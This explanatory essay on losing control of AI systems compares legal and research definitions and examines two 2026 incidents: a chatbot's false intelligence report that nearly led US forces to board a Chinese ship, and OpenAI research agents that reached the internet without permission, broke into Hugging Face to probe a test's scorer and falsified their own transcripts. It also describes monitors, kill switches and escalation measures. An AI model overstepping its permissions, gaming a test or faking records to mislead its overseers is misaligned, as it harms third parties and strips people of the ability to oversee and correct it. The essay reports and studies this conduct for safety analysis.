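# Losing control of a released AI system when its outputs cannot be told from reality

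## Two different failures, and the case where both occur

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Discussion of this problem tends to centre on how capable the system is, what it is inclined to do and whether anyone can switch it off. A separate problem is that AI systems can produce reports, messages, logs, pictures and recordings that people mistake for a true account of the world. An organisation can have either problem without the other. When both occur, people may not notice that they have lost control of a system already in use, because they cannot reliably tell its output from reality.

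An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a mailbox. A program that is told to book a flight, then compares fares, fills in the forms and pays, is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that answers a question and then waits is not. A released system is any AI system in use outside its developer's tests. Some released systems run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can withdraw them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) anyone can download and run, and the developer cannot shut down those copies.

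Provenance is also different from verification. Provenance is the documented origin and history of a record, including who made it, when, with what, and who changed it afterwards. Verification is checking, by any means, whether a claim or record is true. For example, a photograph with perfect provenance can show a staged scene, while an anonymous letter with almost no provenance may be entirely true.

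### Control as a loop

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even extensive discussions of losing control seldom establish what control is. They define people as being in control when they can "set plausibly attainable goals" and then reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of states any of which would do. The definition excludes anything that would come about without their acting, so humanity does not control the sunrise. A person who hopes to win the lottery without cheating is not in control of winning either, because nobody can do that reliably.

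Their simplest worked example is an office that somebody wants to keep within 2 °C of 20 °C. The person sets the goal, and a thermostat controls a heating and cooling unit to meet it, using what Chin and colleagues call a control loop. A thermometer measures the room's temperature (sensing), a rule turns the reading into an instruction (decision-making), and the unit heats or cools the room (intervention). The thermometer then measures again. This second reading gives the room's current temperature and is the only evidence in the loop of whether the last intervention worked.

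A loop must also have enough capacity. The heater needs enough power to cope with a blizzard, and a thermostat that measures the room once a year will fail however good the heater is. Chin and colleagues take this condition from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety holds that a system must have the capacity to counter the disturbances from its surroundings. They distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in practice, because a powerful heater configured never to run at full power is, for this purpose, a weak heater. Their last two conditions are that whoever sets the goals must be able to change them as circumstances change, and that the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

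Suppose the thermometer sticks at 20 °C while the room warms to 30 °C. The heater still works, but the thermostat never signals it to switch off. Suppose instead that the thermometer works but the heater's switch has jammed. The reading rises and the thermostat sends the signal, but the heater keeps running. The room gets equally hot in both cases, but a technician would have to replace a different part in each. If both parts fail together, the display stays at 20 °C, and a technician who frees the switch cannot tell from the display whether the repair worked.

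Supervising an AI agent looks more like another of the paper's examples, a delivery company with trucks and drivers, because heaters do not pursue plans of their own. The company sets routes, schedules and bonuses so that drivers who pursue their own goals also deliver the parcels, but it does not steer the trucks. Some theorists would not call this control. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only perturb a social system, not command it. Chin and colleagues reply that their own meaning of control is very close to what these critics recommend instead, which is observing how a system operates and shaping its conditions. That seems right for present purposes. A team that limits what an agent may spend, and can count on the limit holding, has some control over the outcome even if it dictates none of the agent's steps.

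A finance team might, for example, use an agent to handle suppliers' invoices. The agent reads the mailbox, matches each invoice to an order, and pays. The team's goal is to pay every genuine invoice once and no others. The team senses by reading the agent's log, the daily summary and the bank statement. It decides by comparing these with what it expected. It intervenes by correcting the instructions, withdrawing the permission to pay, or shutting the agent down. Ashby's condition applies here too. A team that samples ten payments a week may have a working shutdown button and still be too slow for an agent that makes thousands.

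Mistaking AI output for reality is a failure of sensing in the loop, as when the daily summary lists a delivery that never happened and the team believes it. If the team spots the wrong payment on the bank statement and withdraws the permission, but the payments continue, intervention has failed. Chin and colleagues list several ways for each step to go wrong. Sensing can fail because information is distorted, coarse or late, or because a sensor is lost entirely. Intervention can fail because the action does not happen, or happens at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

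A team that believes a false summary has no reason to press its shutdown button, so a working button makes no difference while the belief lasts. Being unable to stop the agent does not similarly prevent a team from seeing the damage, calling the bank and warning the suppliers. The thermostat is also a poor model in one respect. Its heater can influence the thermometer only by heating the room, whereas the agent writes the log and the summary that its supervisors use to judge it. Of the three things the team reads, only the bank statement comes from another source.

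### The four combinations

There are four cases, depending on whether people can direct a system and whether they mistake its output for reality.

| | People recognise the output for what it is | People take the output for reality |
|---|---|---|
| **People can direct the system** | A lawyer asks a chatbot for a draft contract, treats it as a machine's draft and checks every clause. | A military analyst passes on a chatbot's false conclusion about a ship's cargo, and commanders act on it. |
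| **People cannot direct the system** | A developer finds a dangerous fault in its open-weight model after thousands of downloads. Everyone knows what the model produces, and the developer cannot recall the copies. | An agent goes on running after its operator has tried to shut it down, and the operator accepts a log entry, written by the agent, that records a shutdown. |

CNN has reported the military case. The other three are illustrations, and whether the open-weight one counts as a loss of control depends on whose control is meant. Each person who downloaded the model can still switch off their own copy, so only the developer, which can no longer withdraw the model, has lost control. Chin and colleagues insist more generally that control comes in degrees, and that a claim of lost control is incomplete unless it specifies who lost it and at what level.

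"For what it is" also covers two separate facts: that an AI system produced the record, and whether what the record describes is true. A person can know the first and be wrong about the second, as when someone believes a chatbot's confident but false answer. In the case of the ship, different people made these two kinds of mistake.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes an episode from that spring, during the US war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated across the US military, falsely claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces came close to boarding the ship because of the report.

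The chain of events began with intelligence about the ship's manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. Hindustan Times, citing CNN, reports that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small, because a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence from government databases and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. Engineers call this kind of credible-sounding but false output a hallucination.

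The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. According to the Israeli news site Ynetnews, military decision-makers habitually treat such reports as reliable. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that the report was formatted like any other and that commanders began preparing to board because of it. Armed personnel got ready and military aircraft took off.

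Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

All of this rests on four unnamed sources, and some parts rest on fewer. Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026) stays close to CNN's wording. It attributes the plans to intercept the ship to all four sources, the preparations of the boarding party to two of them, and the claim that aircraft were in the air to one of those two and another source. CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle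 East, did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP, whose account appeared as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The many retellings all derive from CNN's story, so they don't corroborate it. The outline is specific enough to take seriously, but how close the two countries came to fighting is one source's opinion.

If the account is accurate, nobody lost the ability to direct the chatbot at any stage. It answered the analyst's question and then produced the formatted report the analyst asked for. Nothing in the story suggests that the software resisted an instruction or did anything unasked. Sensing failed, but intervention still worked, and this saved the situation because officials could stop the aircraft and the boarding party once they knew the truth.

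The analyst and the commanders went wrong in different ways. The analyst knew that the conclusion came from a chatbot but did not detect that it was false. The commanders had a document whose ordinary format gave no hint of how it was made, and AI's part in it was discovered only in the late check. A label recording the use of AI would have given the commanders a reason to look harder before anyone took off, but it would have added nothing to what the analyst already knew. The analyst needed to verify the conclusion, for instance by comparing it with the manifest itself.

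Ynetnews does not explain why officials looked again when they did. If staff always re-examine the intelligence before a boarding, the safeguard worked, though aircraft were already in the air, but if someone just happened to have a doubt, the outcome was luck. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how to verify AI-generated information before using it in operational decisions, so a common procedure for AI-assisted reports probably did not trigger the check. Veteran intelligence officials added that the technology increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to the tools may trust them too readily. One source said that the error was not an isolated case. In Ashby's terms, the danger is a mismatch of speeds, because the chatbot shortened the time from a manifest to a finished report, but nobody had shortened the time it takes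 to find out whether the report is true.

Ynetnews reports that CNN contrasted this episode with the fear of AI "going out of control". The contrast holds on the usual meaning of that phrase, but less well on the definition in Chin and colleagues, under which people can lose control through AI without any AI system gaining it. The commanders wanted to stop a shipment of weapons components. By CNN's account the ship carried none, so boarding it could not achieve their goal, and they had no way of knowing this as long as they believed the report.

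## What counts as losing control, tested on the incidents of 2026

The commanders who nearly boarded the Chinese ship had lost control by Chin and colleagues' definition. Lawmakers and AI safety bodies mostly use a narrower one. They ask whether anyone can still direct or stop the AI system, but they disagree about how serious the failure must be. The loosest definition counts any case where an agent ignores an instruction, while the tightest counts only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

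A series of events at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a good test of these definitions. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realise it for nine days.

### Four definitions in use

The International AI Safety Report is a periodic assessment of the evidence on advanced AI, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Its February 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts a scenario as losing control only if AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". It distinguishes such scenarios from the present, in which AI systems sometimes produce output that their developers or users did not intend.

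In the 2025 edition, the second condition was "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left unclear whether people had lost control if they could regain it only with great difficulty and at great cost. Under the 2026 wording, such cases count as loss of control.

The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda that scientists, companies and government institutes from 13 countries helped to write. Its July 2026 version (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) keeps the older condition that AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The two wordings usually agree, but they can diverge. Suppose the only way to stop a system is to disconnect a country's data centres for a month. The path is clear but extremely costly, so the case meets the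 Safety Report's condition and arguably not the Singapore one. If a cheap software patch would stop the system but nobody has worked out which patch, the case meets the Singapore condition because there is no clear path, even though recovery may cost very little.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, defines loss of control as the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" an AI model. This definition, which Stix and colleagues quote, has no condition about recovery. Because of the "or", losing one of these abilities is enough, so a model that its operator can switch off at any moment but cannot reliably steer would qualify.

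The broadest wording is in a US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of AI incidents, including loss of control. An AI system meets the bill's definition of loss of control if it behaves contrary to its instructions, departs from its operators' rules, changes its safety constraints without authorisation, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, or subverts oversight or shutdown. It also meets the definition if it "otherwise" behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity. On the plainer reading, disobedience is enough, so a chatbot that writes 120 words when its user asked for 100 would qualify, though one could argue that "otherwise" extends the requirement of harm to every earlier item.

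A broad definition of loss of control suits a law meant to track incidents, while a narrower one suits an assessment of catastrophic risk. Because the definitions differ, "loss of control has already happened" and "current systems cannot cause loss of control" can both be true at the same time. Anyone who makes either claim needs to specify which definition they are using.

Stix and colleagues also looked at how industries that have used the phrase "loss of control" for longer define it. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, and in road safety that a car rotates away from the driver's intended line. In nuclear power it can mean a chain reaction that ends in an explosion. They concluded that these meanings vary too much, even within a single industry, to settle what the phrase should mean for AI. Still, the aviation and driving meanings show that engineers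 can describe a system as out of control even when recovery is possible and takes only a few seconds.

### Apollo Research's three grades

Stix and colleagues propose replacing the single line with grades on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by keeping the AI system from doing more and by stopping what it has already set in motion. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, which does not include standing the fallen ones up again.

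A deviation, the lowest grade, causes some harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain. A bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, with extinction as the main example.

To see what counts as losing control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost, which they used as a stand-in for severity and persistence. They converted each cost to a score with the formula 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion). An event costing $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase in cost adds just under 7 points.

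Stix and colleagues drew the line between deviation and loss of control at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. A 2011 US government risk assessment had counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once it cost $1 billion, and they adjusted that sum for inflation. All 12 scenarios are well above the line, with the least costly at about $30 billion. Eight count as bounded loss of control, and the other four, all human extinction, count as strict.

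Stix and colleagues found persistence hard to score separately, so they gave each scenario the same score on both axes. Every point therefore falls on the diagonal, and the graph cannot show an event that does little damage but that nobody can stop. A minor fault in an open-weight model would be one example, because the developer can never recall the model. Stix and colleagues defend the shortcut as roughly right for the scenarios they plotted, and it may well be, but it would be wrong for this example.

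The $1 billion threshold is also less firm than it looks, because the same 2011 assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system that did $500 million of damage to a power grid could therefore cause a national-level event by the government's test but only a deviation by Apollo's. It is also unsurprising that the scenarios cluster at the top, since researchers who write about future AI catastrophes have little reason to describe small ones. Stix and colleagues do warn that none of their boundaries is exact.

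Stix and colleagues give two real examples of deviations. A coding agent wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying. Read literally, the EU Code covers both incidents, since nobody could "reliably direct" either agent. Stix and colleagues argue that its drafters cannot have meant this. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, a term it reserves for risks that have significant effects on the EU market and can spread at scale through the value chain. An unwanted purchase has no such effect. This seems the better reading, although it makes a short definition depend on an appendix that few people will look up.

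### Active and passive loss of control

In an active loss of control, the AI system works against people's efforts to direct it. In a passive one, people stop exercising real oversight, and the system does not need to resist anyone. In a footnote, the Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues limits its discussion to the active kind. It describes the passive kind as the result of broad adoption, when society relies too much on AI for decisions and other important functions. The Singapore Consensus includes both kinds in its definition.

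The ship case is closer to the passive side, but one false report is not a loss of control on a societal scale. It would become one if people routinely acted on such reports without checking them. Testing the chatbot alone would not reveal such a habit, so researchers would have to observe how often officers check a report against its sources and how often they overrule it.

Some cases fit neither label well. The Singapore Consensus also covers people who deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and mentions projects in which agents have earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. In these cases the operator gives up control by choice, not because the agent resists or the operator stops paying attention.

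### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which other organisations publish AI models and datasets. The three fullest accounts of what happened there are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a technical report published with it on 26 August, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

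In May, OpenAI was training new research models as agents, and many of them had no permission to use the internet or communicate with one another. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking for it on an internal service that supplied software. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, some of the agents had also reached the internet. A month later, agents gained administrator control over the software service, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it. OpenAI took it offline the next day, tightened access, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

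One of these tests, ExploitGym, asks agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. METR explains that some tasks were accidentally impossible because the test's makers could not always tell whether a weakness was exploitable. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among the 198 unsolved ones.

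On 8 July agents set up a new message board and regained access to the internet. By 13 July the board had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, according to METR's count. About 700 of those 1,200 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data.

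METR concluded that the attack's main purpose was to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. It was not an attempt to escape from OpenAI. The agents could already produce the answers the test asked for, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer had no such check, so nothing the agents found at Hugging Face could have improved their results.

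Some agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and took no part. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. No human had approved anything. The agent had treated that message as authorisation, much as the commanders had treated a chatbot's conclusion as an intelligence finding.

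None of these agents was a released system. A research model that OpenAI never meant to publish did most of the damage, and the public model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was running without its usual safeguards. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings of the public ChatGPT. The figure is OpenAI's own, but a decrease is plausible, which is a reason not to treat the July events as a forecast of what ordinary users will see. Those events still harmed a company that had no part in the test.

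### Who noticed, and how late

The word "incident" suggests one event with one moment of discovery. OpenAI's dates describe several, with very different delays.

| What agents did | Date | Who noticed first | When OpenAI's incident leaders understood | Delay | Could OpenAI stop it then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged notes on an internal service | 12 May | An OpenAI team, in late May | After 6 July | At least 55 days | Yes, but the activity went on |
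| Reached the internet without permission | 26 May | An OpenAI team, at about the same time | After 6 July | At least 41 days | Yes, but the activity went on |
| Took administrator control of that service | 26 June | An OpenAI monitoring tool, on 27 June | 5 July | 9 days | It took the service offline, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July |
| Entered Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 20 July | 9 days | Yes, it stopped the tests on 20 July |
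| Took administrator control of an OpenAI computing cluster | 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool, on 19 July | 19 July | Less than a day | Yes, it began stopping the tests |

The delays in May and June happened despite warning signs. The team that saw the message board in late May evidently did not convey its significance to the people who handled the July outage. On 27 June, responders investigated an alert, traced it to agents in ExploitGym that were using the service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put these missed warnings in its headline. In terms of the control loop, somebody had sensed the problem and the means to intervene existed, but the decision whether to intervene went wrong.

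In July, by contrast, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing outside its own systems, and Hugging Face found out first. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as relayed by Dubach, the first action that the company later recovered took place at 2:28 a.m. UTC on 9 July, the agents entered its production systems on 11 July, and their access ended on 13 July. Counted from that first action, OpenAI's delay was 11 days, not nine.

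Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack but not whose agent it was, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported, but they still did not know which model was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

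For a week, then, nobody who knew about the attack could switch off the agents. That changed only because of a separate event. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI's staff to unusual activity on their own network, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored elsewhere. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI informed the public on 21 July.

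OpenAI says the delay was avoidable. The company already used software to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, in many of its training runs but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident, and a detector will do better on a case that informed its design.

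Most of these dates come from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the story looks, though the long delays don't make it look good. Hugging Face's own timeline also puts the entry on 11 July, so the nine-day figure is based on two companies' accounts. METR's investigators had access to about 1,300 transcripts and spent six days at OpenAI. Their inquiry covered events only through 13 July and left out OpenAI's own investigation, so they did not check what OpenAI noticed and when. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

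METR also found that some agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, because they expected the scorer to read them. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made the record show, in some places, a different command from the one it ran. All the examples METR saw were small. Nothing suggests that these false entries caused OpenAI's delay, since nobody was reading the transcripts at the time. But they are fabricated records in the strict sense, and the agents made them to mislead the person or system checking their work.

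### How the definitions classify it

Whether an incident counts as losing control depends partly on when one asks. The table compares the wiped database with the Hugging Face case before and after OpenAI understood what was happening.

| Definition | Coding agent wipes a database | Hugging Face, 11 to 19 July | Hugging Face, from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it until the runs stopped |
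| EU Code, read literally | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it until the runs stopped |
| EU Code, as a systemic risk | Does not | Probably does not | Does not |
| Singapore Consensus | Does not | Arguable | Does not |
| Safety Report | Does not | Does not | Does not |
| Apollo Research's grades | Deviation | Deviation | Deviation |

The agents' behavior clearly meets the bill's definition of losing control. They went beyond the scope of their task, broke their operators' rules and tampered with records meant for oversight, and any one of these would be enough. The case also fits the literal wording of the EU Code, because OpenAI was not reliably directing the agents, even though it could shut them down.

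It is harder to say whether the attack was a systemic risk in the Code's sense. The damage OpenAI describes was limited. However, many other organisations take models and data from Hugging Face, and on 13 July agents altered one of its private code repositories and proposed the change for adoption. The proposal was closed without being merged or released. If such a change had reached Hugging Face's users, the effect could have spread along the value chain in the way the Code describes. "Probably does not" is therefore a judgement about what happened, and a test based on what could have happened might give the opposite answer.

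The case does not meet the Safety Report's definition, because recovery was not extremely costly in the sense Bengio and colleagues intend. OpenAI stopped the tests within a day or so of the alert. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It also rebuilt a computing cluster and delayed research, at what it calls "significant cost". Nothing in OpenAI's description of the damage suggests a loss anywhere near the $1.4 billion in Apollo's measure.

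The Singapore wording leaves open to whom the path must be clear. On 15 July, OpenAI had an easy way to stop the agents but was not using it, so an observer who could see into both companies would have called the path clear. Hugging Face, which had been attacked by an unknown system, could shut that system out but had no path to controlling it. The drafters probably intended the observer's view. On that reading, until someone connects the damage to its source, a loss of control can look the same to those experiencing it whether or not it meets the definition.

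The agents' conduct was active, since they evaded restrictions and falsified records. The Singapore Consensus adds that in an active loss of control, AI systems undermine control measures "in pursuit of their own goals". That part fits less well, because most of the agents were trying to get a passing score on a test that OpenAI had set them. Some drifted from that goal, and OpenAI quotes reasoning in which agents set aside their assigned tasks to gather access and information for what they called the swarm. There was also a passive failure on the human side, because OpenAI had monitoring software but had not turned it on for these tests. The two kinds of failure made each other worse, so classifying the incident as only one of them would leave out part of the explanation.

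Apollo's distinction between the two parts of persistence is useful here, even if its graph merges them. The agents did not persist. Activity on the message board fell as many runs ended on 12 and 13 July, before OpenAI had intervened, and METR does not know why so many ended then. But the agents left access material behind, and on 19 July agents powered by a different research model came across it and used it to regain administrator control of OpenAI's internal service. Stopping a particular agent was therefore easy, but it did not undo what that agent had made possible for later ones.

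OpenAI describes the episode as a "warning shot" that shows loss of control is possible, rather than as a loss of control itself. It writes that models are approaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control". The stricter definitions support this milder description, though a company also has obvious reasons to prefer it.

### The judgement of February 2026

Five months before the break-in, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the Safety Report that "Current AI systems do not pose immediate loss of control risks". The July events do not refute this under the report's own demanding definition of loss of control, but several of the observations behind the judgement now look less accurate.

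One was that agents could not yet work on their own for long. They failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to obstacles. In July, hundreds of agents pursued shared projects over several days, passed work to successors and found new routes when OpenAI closed the old ones. Their coordination was far from perfect, and OpenAI quotes agents complaining that others were blocking their work. Even so, the February heading's description of long-term autonomous operation as "not yet feasible" no longer fits what agents did together, whatever a single agent could have managed alone.

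Another was that systems had shown the relevant behaviours only in rudimentary forms in the laboratory, and had typically failed in basic ways or been caught. The July agents also began in a laboratory, but they succeeded against another company's working systems. Hugging Face caught them a week before their operator did.

The evidence on persistence has held up better. Bengio and colleagues noted that AI models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing identity checks to rent computing power. Their chart of these skills covers Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were much older than the models OpenAI was testing in July, so its results are of little use now. But the July agents depended on runs that OpenAI had started on its own machines, and they stopped when those runs ended. An agent that could keep itself running elsewhere would have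 been a different and much worse problem.

The Singapore Consensus, dated July 2026, returns to the question with some of the same people. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, sits on its steering committee, and two of its lead writers also worked on the Safety Report. It states that evidence for capabilities that undermine control is growing, but that these "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control". This says little about the Hugging Face case, because the document grew out of a meeting in May and cites the Safety Report for this sentence. It therefore repeats the February judgement without retesting it.

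The rest of its passage on loss of control raises more concern than that sentence suggests. It describes credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace, and calls for guardrails and security measures against them. An invasive species can get out of control by spreading before people notice, without defeating any attempt to control it. In July, the people responsible for the agents were the last to find out.

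## Stopping a released system and confirming that it has stopped

OpenAI could stop its agents in July because they ran on computers it controlled. Releasing a system can remove that option. The remaining options depend on who holds copies of the model's weights (its trained parameters), who owns the computers that run it, and who would suffer if it stopped.

### What people can still do after a release

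A developer that runs a model on its own servers has the most options for stopping it. It can close one customer's account, remove a tool such as web access, replace the model with a corrected version for every user at once, or shut down the servers. But no single switch stops a powerful system, because it runs across many computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains, so companies are building layers of controls. At OpenAI, software that monitors agents' written reasoning alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs for its task. MuleSoft claims that the halt works even if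 the agent tries to evade it, but Axios reports no independent test of this.

OpenAI's rule sensibly requires staff who are unsure to pause. But software can do a lot in half an hour, and the half hour begins only when the monitor raises an alarm. Somebody must also have the authority to act. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used published safety frameworks and laws to reconstruct how a typical developer governs the agents that its own staff use. They found a named role with the power to widen an agent's deployment temporarily before an audit, but no named role with the power to narrow it, or to pause or restrict the agent. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well have such people and not disclose it. They studied internal use, but a similar gap would matter at least as much for a released product,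 where every pause affects paying customers.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. The developer can take down its own download page, publish a corrected version, and ask hosting sites and cloud companies to remove the old one. These steps depend on other people's cooperation and don't remove copies on private disks. The developer also can't see much of what people do with the model after release. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, point out that people can use and modify open models with little oversight.

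In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid authorisation, so that an authority could cut off computing power no matter who held the model's files. According to Axios, the think tank says that existing versions of this technology would need to be made harder to bypass, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. The mechanism would not affect chips sold without it or small models that run on ordinary computers. According to The Future Society, an organisation that works on AI emergency preparedness, no US agency can currently verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. A government trying to stop every copy of a model would therefore have no complete list of places to look.

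An off switch that works can still be hard to use when people depend on the system. Suppose the finance team from the earlier example has relied on its agent for three years, and the staff who used to match invoices by hand have left. If the team switches off the agent now, suppliers will go unpaid. In a hospital or a power company, the harm could be far greater. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) calls the extreme form of this dependence "slow capture", a passive loss of control that builds up over years as people lose the skills to replace the AI systems. He argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise a shutdown when they know that the harm will be manageable. If he is right, a hospital that rehearses working without its AI system is also more likely to shut the system down when it needs to.

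### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's paper is a response plan for catastrophes. It adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control and separates cases where recovery is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. If recovery is impossible, a response plan is useless, and the only thing that helps is hardening infrastructure beforehand so that recovery becomes possible, though still very costly. He divides the costly cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental loss of control, many AI agents might react to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a flash crash. In an adversarial one, an AI system deliberately works against human control.

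Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. Engineers install these mechanisms in advance, they act automatically, and operators can reset them quickly. They work on the assumption that cutting the connections between systems ends the trouble. He adds that a circuit breaker must fail safe, meaning that it disconnects the systems if it is itself compromised.

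An adversary could adapt to a circuit breaker and exploit a quick reset. Against such an adversary, Gruetzemacher borrows the escalation ladder from nuclear strategy. Officials deliberately authorise each step, at progressively higher levels of government, and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

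| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0: disrupts one facility at most | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools used against the system |
| 1: restricts critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, national network segmentation, emergency controls on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
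| 2: shuts down critical infrastructure widely | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, severed cross-border links | Shutdown of power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse |

Class 2 measures could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for these measures because a false alarm would itself be a disaster.

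To choose a column, responders must know what kind of incident they face, and they may not. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise of the same name, in which players acted as senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Across four runs, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as widely as the scenario assumed. The exercise can't establish whether that is true, because its designers decided how far the agents had spread. The disagreement over attribution is more informative, because Hugging Face faced the same uncertainty for several days in July.

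### What the global options would cost

Some responses would have to reach every country at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, examines three that the United States might conceivably carry out quickly and alone.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its peak, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. However, a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field tenfold, and data centres may be as well shielded. Each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them. Other nuclear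 powers could mistake the operation for a first strike. The pulses would also wreck power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI system, which might survive on shielded machines or be restored from backups. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable.

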